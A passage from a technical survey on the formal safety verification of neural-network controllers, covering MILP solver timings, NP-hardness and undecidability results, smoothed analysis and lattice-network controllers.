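| Schwan and colleagues | Power converter, compared with MPC | 2 | Varied | 1 | 9.5 | Exponential growth | Not stated |
| Sosnin and Tsay | Linear system | 4 | 60 | 4 | 10 | 19 min for bounds, then 5.7 s | 100 of 100 |
| *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* | Cart kept in a safe region | 2 | 3 | 1, valid for all later steps | Not stated | 0.016 s | Yes |
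| *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* | Drifting car | 2 | 44 | Whole manoeuvre | Not stated | 0.039 s | Yes |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cart on a spring | 4 | 150–600 | 20 | Not stated | 2–3 s | Enclosure |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | 250–1,000 | 50 | Not stated | 19–49 min | Enclosure |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aircraft | 6 | 96–384 | 10 | Not stated | 97–120 min | Enclosure |

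The rows give a rough idea of scale, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the queries differ and the computers range from an ordinary 2018 desktop to a workstation running 32 threads. The exact checks over several steps involve up to four state variables and tens of units, or a few hundred binary variables per step. The checks that use enclosures involve up to six state variables, 1,000 units or 50 steps, though not all at once.

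### What goes into an average

An average solving time depends on how researchers count queries the solver did not finish. Akintunde and colleagues compared NSVerify with four other tools on 81 networks, with a limit of two hours each. The test had no control loop. Each network has two identical halves whose outputs cancel, plus a positive constant, and the task was to prove that the network's output is always positive.

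They report that NSVerify had the lowest average time. I calculated the last column below, which gives the lowest average each tool could have had if every failure counted as the full two hours and every successful proof took no time.

| Tool | Proved, out of 81 | Reported average | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSVerify | 51 | 2,107 s | 2,667 s |
| Reluplex | 43 | 2,136 s | 3,378 s |
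| MIP | 56 | 2,430 s | 2,222 s |
| Planet | 52 | 2,808 s | 2,578 s |
| BaB | 24 | 5,213 s | 5,067 s |

The averages for NSVerify and Reluplex are too low to include two hours for every failure. Some runs may have ended early because they ran out of memory, which also counts as a failure in this comparison. If the average includes only the time until such a run stopped, failing sooner lowers a tool's average. MIP, another group's implementation of the same basic encoding as NSVerify, proved five more networks than NSVerify but has a higher reported average.

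Leaving out the failures, as Sosnin and Tsay did, creates a different problem, because the hardest cases then don't count at all.

Time limits can also distort speed-ups. When Akinwande and colleagues computed backward sets for the car, an older MILP-based tool took 4,740 to 5,501 seconds, compared with 55 to 101 seconds for the basic version of their own method. But the older tool often hit the 15-minute limit on each solver call. With a longer limit, it might have taken more time and returned a tighter set, so the speed-up of about 50 to 90 times partly reflects the choice of limit.

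Suppose 95 queries out of 100 take one second each and the other five would take ten hours each. With a one-hour time limit, the average over the solved queries is one second. If each timeout counts as an hour, the average is about three minutes. Without a limit, the average would be half an hour, but the median is one second in all three cases.

Running times like these are called heavy-tailed, which means a few very long runs dominate the average. Branch and bound can easily produce them because each further level of splitting can double the number of nodes, so small differences between two queries can lead to large differences in time. Solver benchmarks often use a geometric mean to reduce the influence of the longest runs. For times of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, the ordinary mean is 278 seconds and the geometric mean is 32.

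A check over a horizon is complete only when every query has finished, so neither figure is quite what an engineer needs. If each of 20 queries had an independent 5% chance of hitting the time limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. In practice the timeouts would probably cluster at the later steps, where the programs are largest. The share of queries solved within a stated limit at each step would be more useful than any average.

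### The same program, a different time

Running times can also vary when the program stays the same. A solver often has to choose between options that look equally good, such as two binary variables to split on, and an arbitrary choice near the top of the tree can lead to a very different search. Changing Gurobi's random seed or reordering the constraints can affect these choices. Neither changes the answer, apart from numerical errors.

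The pendulum table gives a rough idea of how large this effect might be. At seven steps, the query with ε = π/200 took 70 seconds, while the neighbouring queries took 33 and 29 seconds. These programs differ only in the value of ε, but that value can also affect the difficulty and even change the answer, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure random variation. The same caution applies to the car and aircraft results, where the medium controllers took less time than the small ones.

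Measuring solving times reliably would mean solving each program with several seeds and reporting the spread. The timings for the pendulum, the car and the aircraft are single figures. The paper on provably safe training gives a spread for many of its times, but the spread is across successive queries, made as the network changes during training. Its network-size experiments were each run only once, because the older method in the comparison took so long. A difference of 20% or 30% between two methods in such a table might disappear with a different seed, but a factor of 100 probably would not.

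### Will faster solvers fix it?

Akintunde and colleagues chose Gurobi because of its results on Hans Mittelmann's solver benchmarks, and they expected their own times to improve as solvers did. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimated that better algorithms had made general-purpose MILP solvers about 50 times as fast over those two decades and better hardware another 20 times, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. They stress that the gains varied enormously between problems, and that many programs the old solvers could not finish in a reasonable time now take seconds.

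Public benchmarks draw on problems such as scheduling and network design, so an average gain on them may not carry over to safety queries. The most direct evidence on neural networks is Bonami and Achterberg's comparison of Gurobi 9.5 with Gurobi 10, where the gain came mainly from a feature written for neural networks.

Open-source solvers such as SCIP and HiGHS can read the same programs, but their solving times can't be inferred from times measured with Gurobi. Graphics processors already help with one part of the work, computing the units' ranges. Zhang and Xu used them to do this with CROWN for their image classifiers.

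Exponential growth also limits how much a faster solver helps. If each step triples the solving time, a solver that is 1,000 times as fast can handle about six more steps in the same time. For the pendulum, that would extend the check from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds of motion. Cutting the growth from threefold to twofold per step, perhaps with tighter bounds, would make the query for step 20 more than 2,000 times as fast, a bigger gain than two decades of better solvers and computers.

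## What exactly has been proved hard?

Tighter bounds and better solvers slow the growth in solving time but do not stop it. The NP-hardness theorems imply that no algorithm can check every controller in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Researchers prove these theorems by constructing networks whose safety queries have the same answers as logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

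### A formula turned into a network

The logic problem is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "a or b or not c", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

Soltanalian, in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. A literal has the value x, or 1 − x if it is negated. A clause whose literals have values p, q and r gets four units:

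ReLU(p − 1/2), ReLU(q − 1/2) and ReLU(r − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3

ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1

The network's output is the total over all clauses. For a single clause, it works out like this:

| (p, q, r) | Three literal units | Fourth unit | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

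The literal units add 1/3 for each true literal, and the fourth unit subtracts the excess when more than one is true. So a satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one 0.

Inputs can also be fractions, which stand for neither true nor false, so the proof has to show that fractions can't produce a higher output. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the clause total equals

(|p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2| + |r − 1/2|)/3 + min((p + q + r)/3, 1/3) − 1/2.

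The first term is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if p, q and r are each 0 or 1. The second term is at most 1/3. So a clause contributes at most 1/3, and it contributes exactly 1/3 only when its literals are each 0 or 1 and at least one is 1. For a formula with m clauses, the network can output m/3 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

Soltanalian proves the stronger result that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum is therefore (m − unsat)/3, where m is the number of clauses and unsat is the smallest number of them that any assignment leaves false. For example, one formula consists of the eight clauses that contain a, b and c with every possible combination of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula's 32-unit network has a maximum of 7/3 instead of 8/3. Soltanalian also built networks with 72 to 188 units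 from 18 random formulas and maximised their outputs using big-M MILPs. The results matched the theorem to within rounding error.

If the network is a controller and an action of m/3 or more is unsafe, the safety query has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Building the network takes little time, so a fast algorithm for all safety queries would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

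The same network is a bad case for the LP relaxation. A literal unit's input lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and with those exact bounds the big-M relaxation lets the unit output up to half of its literal's value. If every input is 1/2, each literal unit can output 1/4. A clause's three literal units together then add 1/2 to its total, the fourth unit subtracts 1/6, and the clause scores 1/3. The relaxation's maximum is therefore m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not, so it gives no information about satisfiability until the solver starts to branch or add cuts.

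### Evidence for "unsafe" and evidence for "safe"

Katz and colleagues published the original NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks in 2017, together with their tool Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the theorem but found and repaired gaps in its proof.

One gap was in a small network that Katz and colleagues had included to reject any input not close to 0 or 1, but which also let through every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with a network that computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Soltanalian's network uses the same absolute value. Katz and colleagues also fixed the gap, in a slightly different way, in a longer version of their paper.

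The other gap was in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, which requires short evidence for every "yes, it can be unsafe" answer. Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input as the evidence, but an input is a list of real numbers, and they hadn't ruled out that every unsafe input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLU units instead. Once the pattern is known, the rest is a linear program, just as the MILP becomes one when every δ has a value. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing limit on the number of digits, which makes an unsafe input valid evidence too.

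The argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units, k, stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs and other components the network has. This is because a network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k activation patterns.

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Verifying ReLU networks in general is NP-complete, and so are MILPs posed as yes-or-no questions. Translating an easy problem into a MILP can make it look hard, but the general ReLU problem is already hard before the translation.

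Deciding whether every permitted input is safe is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite question, whether some permitted input is unsafe, is NP-complete. An unsafe controller always has a short counterexample, but nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short for a safe one. If there were one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. A completed branch-and-bound tree proves safety, but it may have exponentially many nodes.

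The problem stays hard in the worst case under several restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one positive and 0. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) covers the simplest kind of safety condition, an upper limit on a single output. For a network with one hidden layer, checking that limit is coNP-hard over any set of inputs that contains an open set, so the check can be hard even when the starting region is very small.

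Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves. Methods that enclose the reachable set in a box can be fast and sound, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within, say, ten times the true maximum for every network.

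### From one step to n steps

Akintunde and colleagues extended the result to closed-loop systems. They proved that deciding whether a system can reach a target set is NP-complete, both for one step and for n steps.

The proof for one step uses the 3-SAT network from the paper by Katz and colleagues in the controller, with a system that copies the action into its state. The state after one step is then the network's output, so it can be unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the dynamics only copy the action, the difficulty comes entirely from the controller.

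More steps don't make the problem easier. To see why, let the state have two parts, the network's inputs x and the most recent action y:

x(t+1) = x(t)

y(t+1) = u(t)

The controller reads only x, which never changes, so it produces the same action at every step. After one or more steps, y is the network's output, so the n-step query has the same answer as the one-step query.

The n-step problem is in NP if n is fixed or the input's size is at least n. The on-off patterns for all n steps, or a suitable starting state, serve as evidence. Checking either one means going through n copies of the network and the dynamics, which takes polynomial time under these conditions. This argument doesn't cover short queries that contain a very large n, because the check could then take more than polynomial time.

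### A long horizon, or none

The size of a query depends on the notation used for the horizon. A horizon of 72,000 takes 72,000 strokes in unary but only 17 digits in binary, where doubling the horizon makes the query just one symbol longer.

The size of the MILP is proportional to the horizon, and so exponential in the number of binary digits used to write the horizon down. Just writing the program out would take exponential time by that measure. The pendulum in Akintunde and colleagues' experiments takes a step every 0.05 seconds, so an hour of motion has 72,000 steps. At 246 binary variables per step, the program for the last step would have about 17.7 million binary variables.

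Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, work out what this does to the problem's complexity. They study a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units in each layer, though it can have many layers. The network receives its own output as its next input, over and over. If a system copies the action into its state, as in the one-step proof, then the network is a controller and each pass through it is one time step. The question is whether some start in a given box leads to a target box:

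| Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Given in unary | NP-complete |
| Given in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The class NEXP resembles NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

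Bournez and colleagues prove all three by making the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores the whole tape as one base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. The tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. A tape that begins with 0 gives a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that begins with 1 gives a number between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous piecewise-linear function to read the first symbol. To remove that symbol, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the symbol's digit. For the tape 011, this gives 4 × 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4, or the tape 11.

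Two of the four coordinates store the machine's internal state and the tape on either side of its current position. A third is working space. The fourth flags invalid digits. It is needed because a box of starting states also contains numbers with 0s and 2s among their digits, which don't correspond to any tape, and a continuous function can't convert a box of numbers into valid tapes unless it maps them all to the same one. The fourth coordinate starts at 0, rises as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and never falls. The target box requires this coordinate to be 0 and the machine to be in its accepting state, so a trajectory can reach it only by simulating a real computation that accepts.

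The version with no horizon is undecidable even for a single starting state. A general method for deciding whether the system ever reaches the target would also decide whether a Turing machine ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. A simulation will eventually reach the target if the system does, but if it hasn't after a billion steps, it still might later.

The MILP encoding needs a finite horizon because it contains one copy of the network and the dynamics for each step, and a MILP must be finite. No other encoding can remove this requirement in general. If a procedure could turn every query without a horizon into an equivalent finite MILP, solving that MILP would decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

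Akintunde and colleagues have a procedure for unlimited time, but it may never finish. It computes the states reachable within one step, within two steps and so on, until another step adds nothing new. A system that starts at 1 and halves its state at each step reaches 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so every step adds a new state and the procedure runs forever. Yet the system never goes above 1, because halving a number between 0 and 1 gives another number between 0 and 1. A one-step check, like the one described earlier for the cart that stays in its safe region, proves this for all time. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but such a proof still exists for many individual systems.

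Published experiments check between one and 50 steps, so the NP-completeness result is the relevant one. It also applies to a single pass through a deep network of width four. According to Bournez and colleagues, networks with one unit per layer can be checked in polynomial time, checking those with three is NP-complete, and the case of two is open. For smooth units such as tanh and sigmoid, a version of the problem that allows a small error is NP-complete at width six.

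### What NP-completeness leaves open

An NP-completeness theorem is about how the solving time for the worst queries in an infinite family grows with their size. It implies nothing about any particular query, so it doesn't conflict with Gurobi's short solving time for the cart.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard a typical query is. The 3-SAT networks have weights chosen to represent a formula, and there is no particular reason to expect a controller trained to stop a cart to resemble one. Trained controllers could still be hard to check, and Soltanalian proves that even random noise in the weights does not make every network easy to check.

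Nor does the theorem determine how fast the worst-case time grows. If P differs from NP, the time isn't polynomial, but many other growth rates remain possible. In this table, k is the number of unstable units and the entries are numbers of operations:

| Worst-case time | k = 100 | k = 400 | Possible if P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k³ | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 | No |
| 2^√k | 1,024 | about 1,000,000 | Yes |
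| 2^(k/10) | 1,024 | about 10^12 | Yes |
| 2^k | about 10^30 | about 10^120 | Yes |

NP-completeness doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^√k operations. Such an algorithm would be faster than the polynomial one at both of these sizes, and its worst case would be acceptable for a 400-unit controller. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm that took k^100 operations would be useless, so even a proof that P equals NP might not help with checking controllers.

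*ETH and SETH lower bounds* (Pilipczuk, 2017) makes the same point about another NP-complete problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The best algorithm at the time took about 1.657^n steps for n points. The assumption that P differs from NP seems too weak to settle whether 2^√n steps could be enough. Researchers needed a stronger assumption to draw conclusions about the exponent, and for many years they used the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

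### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 0. Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, refuted it. OpenAI announced its algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

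The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so a subexponential algorithm can still be slow. Cook describes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali that shows more directly why no constant c can work. For any fixed ε > 0, the proof gives an algorithm whose running time grows like 2^(εn), ignoring polynomial factors.

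ETH implied that exact safety verification takes time exponential in the number of units in the network, but that conclusion has now lost its support. It followed from ETH because a standard result lets us consider only formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Soltanalian's translation turns such a formula into a network with four units per clause, so the number of units is also proportional to the number of variables.

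More specific lower bounds also assume ETH, so its refutation leaves them unproved. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a brute-force method can check them one at a time. In a version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, less than two months before the refutation, Froese and colleagues concluded that this method is essentially optimal, because the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed.

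Their paper also contains hardness results that don't use ETH. Some assume that P ≠ NP. Others assume a stronger conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], and make it unlikely that the number of inputs can be kept out of the exponent of the running time. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if this conjecture were false, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm. While people believed ETH, that was a good reason to believe the conjecture too. Now that such an algorithm exists, the reason is gone, but the conjecture could still be true because the algorithm's existence doesn't imply that FPT = W[1].

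| Result | What it assumes | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for one-step or n-step queries | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time algorithm when the horizon is in binary | Nothing unproved | Unchanged |
| No algorithm at all without a horizon | Nothing unproved | Unchanged |
| Exact checks need exponential time in the number of units | ETH | No longer supported |
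| Checking linear regions one at a time is essentially optimal | ETH | No longer supported |
| The exponent must depend on the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still conditional, with less reason to believe the condition |

A lower bound may still be true after the assumption behind it is refuted. The refutation doesn't automatically provide a subexponential algorithm for ReLU networks, because the reduction only turns formulas into networks. Networks can also be translated into formulas, since the problem is in NP, but the formula has to represent the network's arithmetic digit by digit. If a network with 100 units became a formula with 100,000 variables, a subexponential algorithm for the formula could easily take longer than trying all 2^100 on-off patterns.

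Szeider's calculation shows how far OpenAI's algorithm is from practical use, even for 3-SAT. If a formula has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, the paper's main version of the algorithm tries every assignment. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated running time, does the same below 2^131071 variables and clauses. 2^131071 has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Anyone checking a controller this year has the same tools as before October, and Gurobi will take just as long.

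## Does the hardness disappear for controllers that were not built to be hard?

People usually defend solvers such as Gurobi by arguing that the hard cases are contrived. The 3-SAT networks have weights that encode a logic formula and thresholds at exactly 1/2 and 1/3, and nobody trains a controller to look like that. If the difficulty depends on such precise numbers, a tiny random change to every weight should remove it. Trained weights already contain small random variations, so safety queries for real controllers would then nearly always be easy.

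### Why noise makes linear programs easy

Smoothed analysis can test arguments like this. An adversary picks the worst input they can find, random noise slightly changes each number in it, and the analyst computes the average running time over the noise. If that average is polynomial whatever the adversary picks, hard inputs may still exist, but a small random change to one will almost always produce an easy one.

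Spielman and Teng developed the idea to explain the speed of the simplex method, which solves linear programs. The points that satisfy a linear program's constraints form a shape with flat sides, and if the objective has a best value, at least one corner reaches it. The simplex method moves between neighbouring corners, improving the objective. On some distorted n-dimensional cubes, a standard version of the method visits all 2^n corners, but on practical problems it usually needs far fewer steps. In 2004, Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average over random noise added to the constraints.

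Branch and bound solves a linear program at each node, often with the simplex method. This result therefore helps explain why a single node takes so little time, but it does not bound the number of nodes.

### Noise and safety queries

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* applies smoothed analysis to the whole problem. The adversary picks a ReLU network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and constant then gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that, unless BPP contains NP, no sound and complete method runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network the adversary could pick. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists doubt that it contains NP.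 The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which no unit reads more than three inputs.

The proof compares the safety margin with the total effect of the noise. For a formula with m clauses, the 3-SAT network's maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can make true. If an unsatisfiable formula has an assignment that makes all but one clause true, its network's maximum is only 1/3 below the value for a satisfiable formula, however large m is. The noise affects more weights as m grows, so for a large formula its total effect exceeds this difference. The defence is therefore right that the ordinary NP-hardness proof depends on precise weights.

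Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's maximum is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A safety limit halfway between them, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The proof shows that the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger however large the network is.

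The bound on the noise is a sum of many independent terms, so it is rarely far from its average. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for m = 64 clauses. A verifier that is fast on average would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the logic problem. The algorithm would build the network, add noise, run the verifier, and stop it if it takes 100 times its average time.

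Soltanalian also illustrated the scaling numerically by joining copies of an eight-clause formula. When every copy contained a clause that had to be false, the proof's bound guaranteed the right answer half the time at a noise level that stayed near 0.0011, from one copy to 128. When only one copy contained such a clause, that level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as copies were added. The theorem's noise level is probably lower than necessary. In a separate test with noise of 0.042, more than 80 times the theorem's level, products of 128 copies kept the right answer 99% of the time.

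But the adversary still picks the network before the noise is added, so we can't infer from the theorem how long Gurobi will take with a network trained to stop a cart. The theorem shows only that the messiness of real networks' weights is not enough to explain short solving times. Soltanalian leaves open whether exact checks become easy for networks with few inputs, few unstable units or a special structure, and controllers often have at least one of these features.

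### Few inputs, few regions

The 3-SAT networks need one input for every variable in the formula, so the hard ones have many inputs. A controller's inputs are usually the state variables, and the cart has two.

As with the 240-unit network timed earlier, the units of a single hidden layer switch along straight boundaries, so most on-off patterns never occur when there are few inputs. In general, n boundaries in d dimensions create at most

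C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 60 units in one layer, the limits are:

| Inputs | Most regions possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,831 |
| 4 | 523,686 |
| 6 | about 56 million |
| 12 | about 1.8 trillion |
| 60 or more | 2^60, or about 10^18 |

With four inputs, at most 523,686 of the 10^18 patterns can occur. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes advantage of this limit. It uses a known method to list the regions without trying every pattern, then solves one linear program in each region for each safety limit. For a fixed number of inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of units. Excluding the time spent solving the linear programs, doubling the number of units multiplies the bound on the running time by 16 for two inputs and by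 64 for four.

The small number of regions also limits a MILP solver's search, although the solver doesn't list them. In a one-step query with one hidden layer, fixing a unit on or off confines the state to one side of that unit's boundary. The solver discards a node once the on/off choices that define it contradict each other, so for the 60-unit network, at most 523,686 nodes can remain at any level of the search tree.

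A small starting set can reduce the count further, because a unit is unstable only if its boundary crosses the set. If ten of the 60 boundaries cross it, four inputs allow at most 386 regions. Many controllers have this advantage in practice, but a small starting set doesn't guarantee it, since all the boundaries could cross that set.

### Depth and repeated steps

Each further layer can divide every existing region again. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer's units also switch along straight boundaries, so the same method can list the smaller regions, and so on through the network. The limit on the total number of regions is the product of the limits for each layer.

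Later time steps have the same effect when the dynamics are linear, because the program contains another copy of the network for each step. The starting state still has only four variables, but its regions can be much smaller and far more numerous:

| Controller with four inputs | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 60 units | 523,686 | about 10^23 |
| Six layers of ten units | about 3 × 10^15 | about 10^62 |
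| All on-off patterns of 60 units | about 10^18 | about 10^72 |

These counts are consistent with Sosnin and Tsay's four-step tests, in which the six-layer controllers were much harder for Gurobi than the single-layer ones. Looser relaxations in deep programs could also explain the difference.

These limits can be far too high. The cart's starting rectangle, for example, splits into only eight regions over five steps. But a very simple system can reach its limit. Let the state x start between 0 and 1, with x' = x + u and

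u = ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The next state is 2x when x is below 1/2 and 2 − 2x when it is above. Each step stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back onto itself, which doubles the number of linear pieces. With one input and one unstable unit per step, 20 steps produce 1,048,576 pieces, and every combination of the 20 binary variables occurs.

This system is still easy to check because its reachable set is always the interval from 0 to 1 and a box computed at each step is exact. So a large number of regions doesn't make a query hard, but the small number of inputs no longer explains why this one is easy. Controllers that pull every state towards a target tend to shrink sets instead of stretching them, which may be why the cart has so few regions.

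### Can the number of inputs stay out of the exponent?

Listing regions takes roughly n^(hd) steps for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units. With 12 inputs and one layer of 100 units, that is 10^24 steps. An algorithm that took 2^d × n³ steps would need about four billion. Both counts are polynomial once d is fixed, but in the second the exponent of n doesn't depend on d. A problem that has an algorithm of this second kind is called fixed-parameter tractable.

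Froese and colleagues give evidence that checking ReLU networks isn't one of them. They start with the problem of choosing one node of each colour from a graph with k colours, so that every two chosen nodes are connected. They then build a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, where each input selects the node of one colour. The network's maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if such a choice exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. A graph with thousands of nodes and five colours therefore gives a network with many units but only five inputs, whereas the 3-SAT construction needs more inputs as the formula gains variables.

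This construction rules out fixed-parameter tractability if FPT ≠ W[1], which is still an open conjecture. The sharper limit on the exponent lost its support along with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because it relied on a lower bound for finding groups of connected nodes. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists that bound among the results that depended on the hypothesis.

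Froese and colleagues also prove NP-hardness for networks with a single input, provided the number of layers can grow, and the refutation doesn't affect that result. The bound on the time needed to list regions doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If the numbers of state variables, layers and time steps are fixed, a ReLU controller with linear dynamics can be checked exactly in polynomial time, though the exponent may be too large for this to be useful.

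### Controllers made of minimums and maximums

Engineers can also choose a kind of network that is easier to check. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of the state, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of those minimums. For example, the controller

u = max(min(−x, 1), −1)

applies the action −x but never goes beyond the limits −1 and 1. It contains three linear functions (−x, 1 and −1) in two groups. ReLU units can compute minimums and maximums, so this is a ReLU network with a particular layout. With enough linear functions, it can represent anything that an ordinary ReLU network can.

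A lattice network's output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. In the example, this happens at x = −1 and x = 1. N linear functions give at most N(N−1)/2 such boundaries. With 32 linear functions and two inputs, there are at most 496 boundaries and 123,257 regions. The boundaries can be computed directly from the network's weights, whereas in an ordinary deep network, a later layer's boundaries depend on how the earlier layers transform the input.

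Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, prove that the exact reachable set after one step can be computed in polynomial time for linear dynamics and a fixed number of state variables. The exponents are large, however. With N linear functions and N groups, their bound grows like N^16 for two state variables and N^44 for four, not counting the time to solve the linear programs. Computing the tightest box around the reachable set takes less time, with exponents of 8 and 12. Both results cover only one step. The exact set can consist of many pieces, and each piece can split again at the next step.

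Ferlez and Shoukry's practical tool, L-TLLBox, avoids listing the regions. It bounds the controller's output over a box of states, and if that bound isn't tight enough, it divides the box and tries again. They compared it with NNV, a reachability tool for neural networks, on 40 lattice controllers with two state variables. The task was to enclose the reachable sets over three steps, with a limit of four days on one processor core.

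| Linear functions | L-TLLBox finished | NNV finished |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 16 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 24 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 32 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the 11 problems that both tools finished, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times as fast as NNV, and its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's. At the extreme, L-TLLBox took 25 seconds and NNV took about 39 hours. NNV received the controllers as ordinary networks and couldn't exploit their layout. The comparison didn't include a MILP solver, so it doesn't show how Gurobi would have done.

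Evidence for larger numbers of inputs is weaker. In *Fast BATLLNN*, Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) checked random lattice networks with 64 linear functions and between one and 30 inputs, and none reached the time limit. However, they suspect that their random generator eventually produces networks that need about the same amount of work, whatever the number of inputs. The earlier tests by Ferlez and Shoukry also don't show how long a proof of safety would take. Every random system they checked failed to stay within the given region, so the program nearly always stopped early at a counterexample.

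The main drawback of a lattice network is its size. The stretching and folding system has 2^20 (more than a million) different linear formulas after 20 steps. A deep ReLU network with two units in each of 20 layers can compute the same function, but a lattice network would need a separate linear function for each formula. Converting an existing deep controller may therefore be impractical, and it makes more sense to train a lattice controller from the start. Checking lattice controllers is also still NP-hard, because a lattice network with enough inputs can represent a 3-SAT formula.

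### Training with the check in mind

Training can also use the reachable set directly. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* computes how much the starting set would have to be scaled for the reachable set to just touch the unsafe set. If the starting set would have to grow, the controller is safe, so training changes the weights to increase the scale factor. The exact factor comes from a MILP, but its solution often doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so it doesn't provide a useful gradient. Training therefore uses the gradient of an LP relaxation, and the MILP is used only to check whether the network has become safe.

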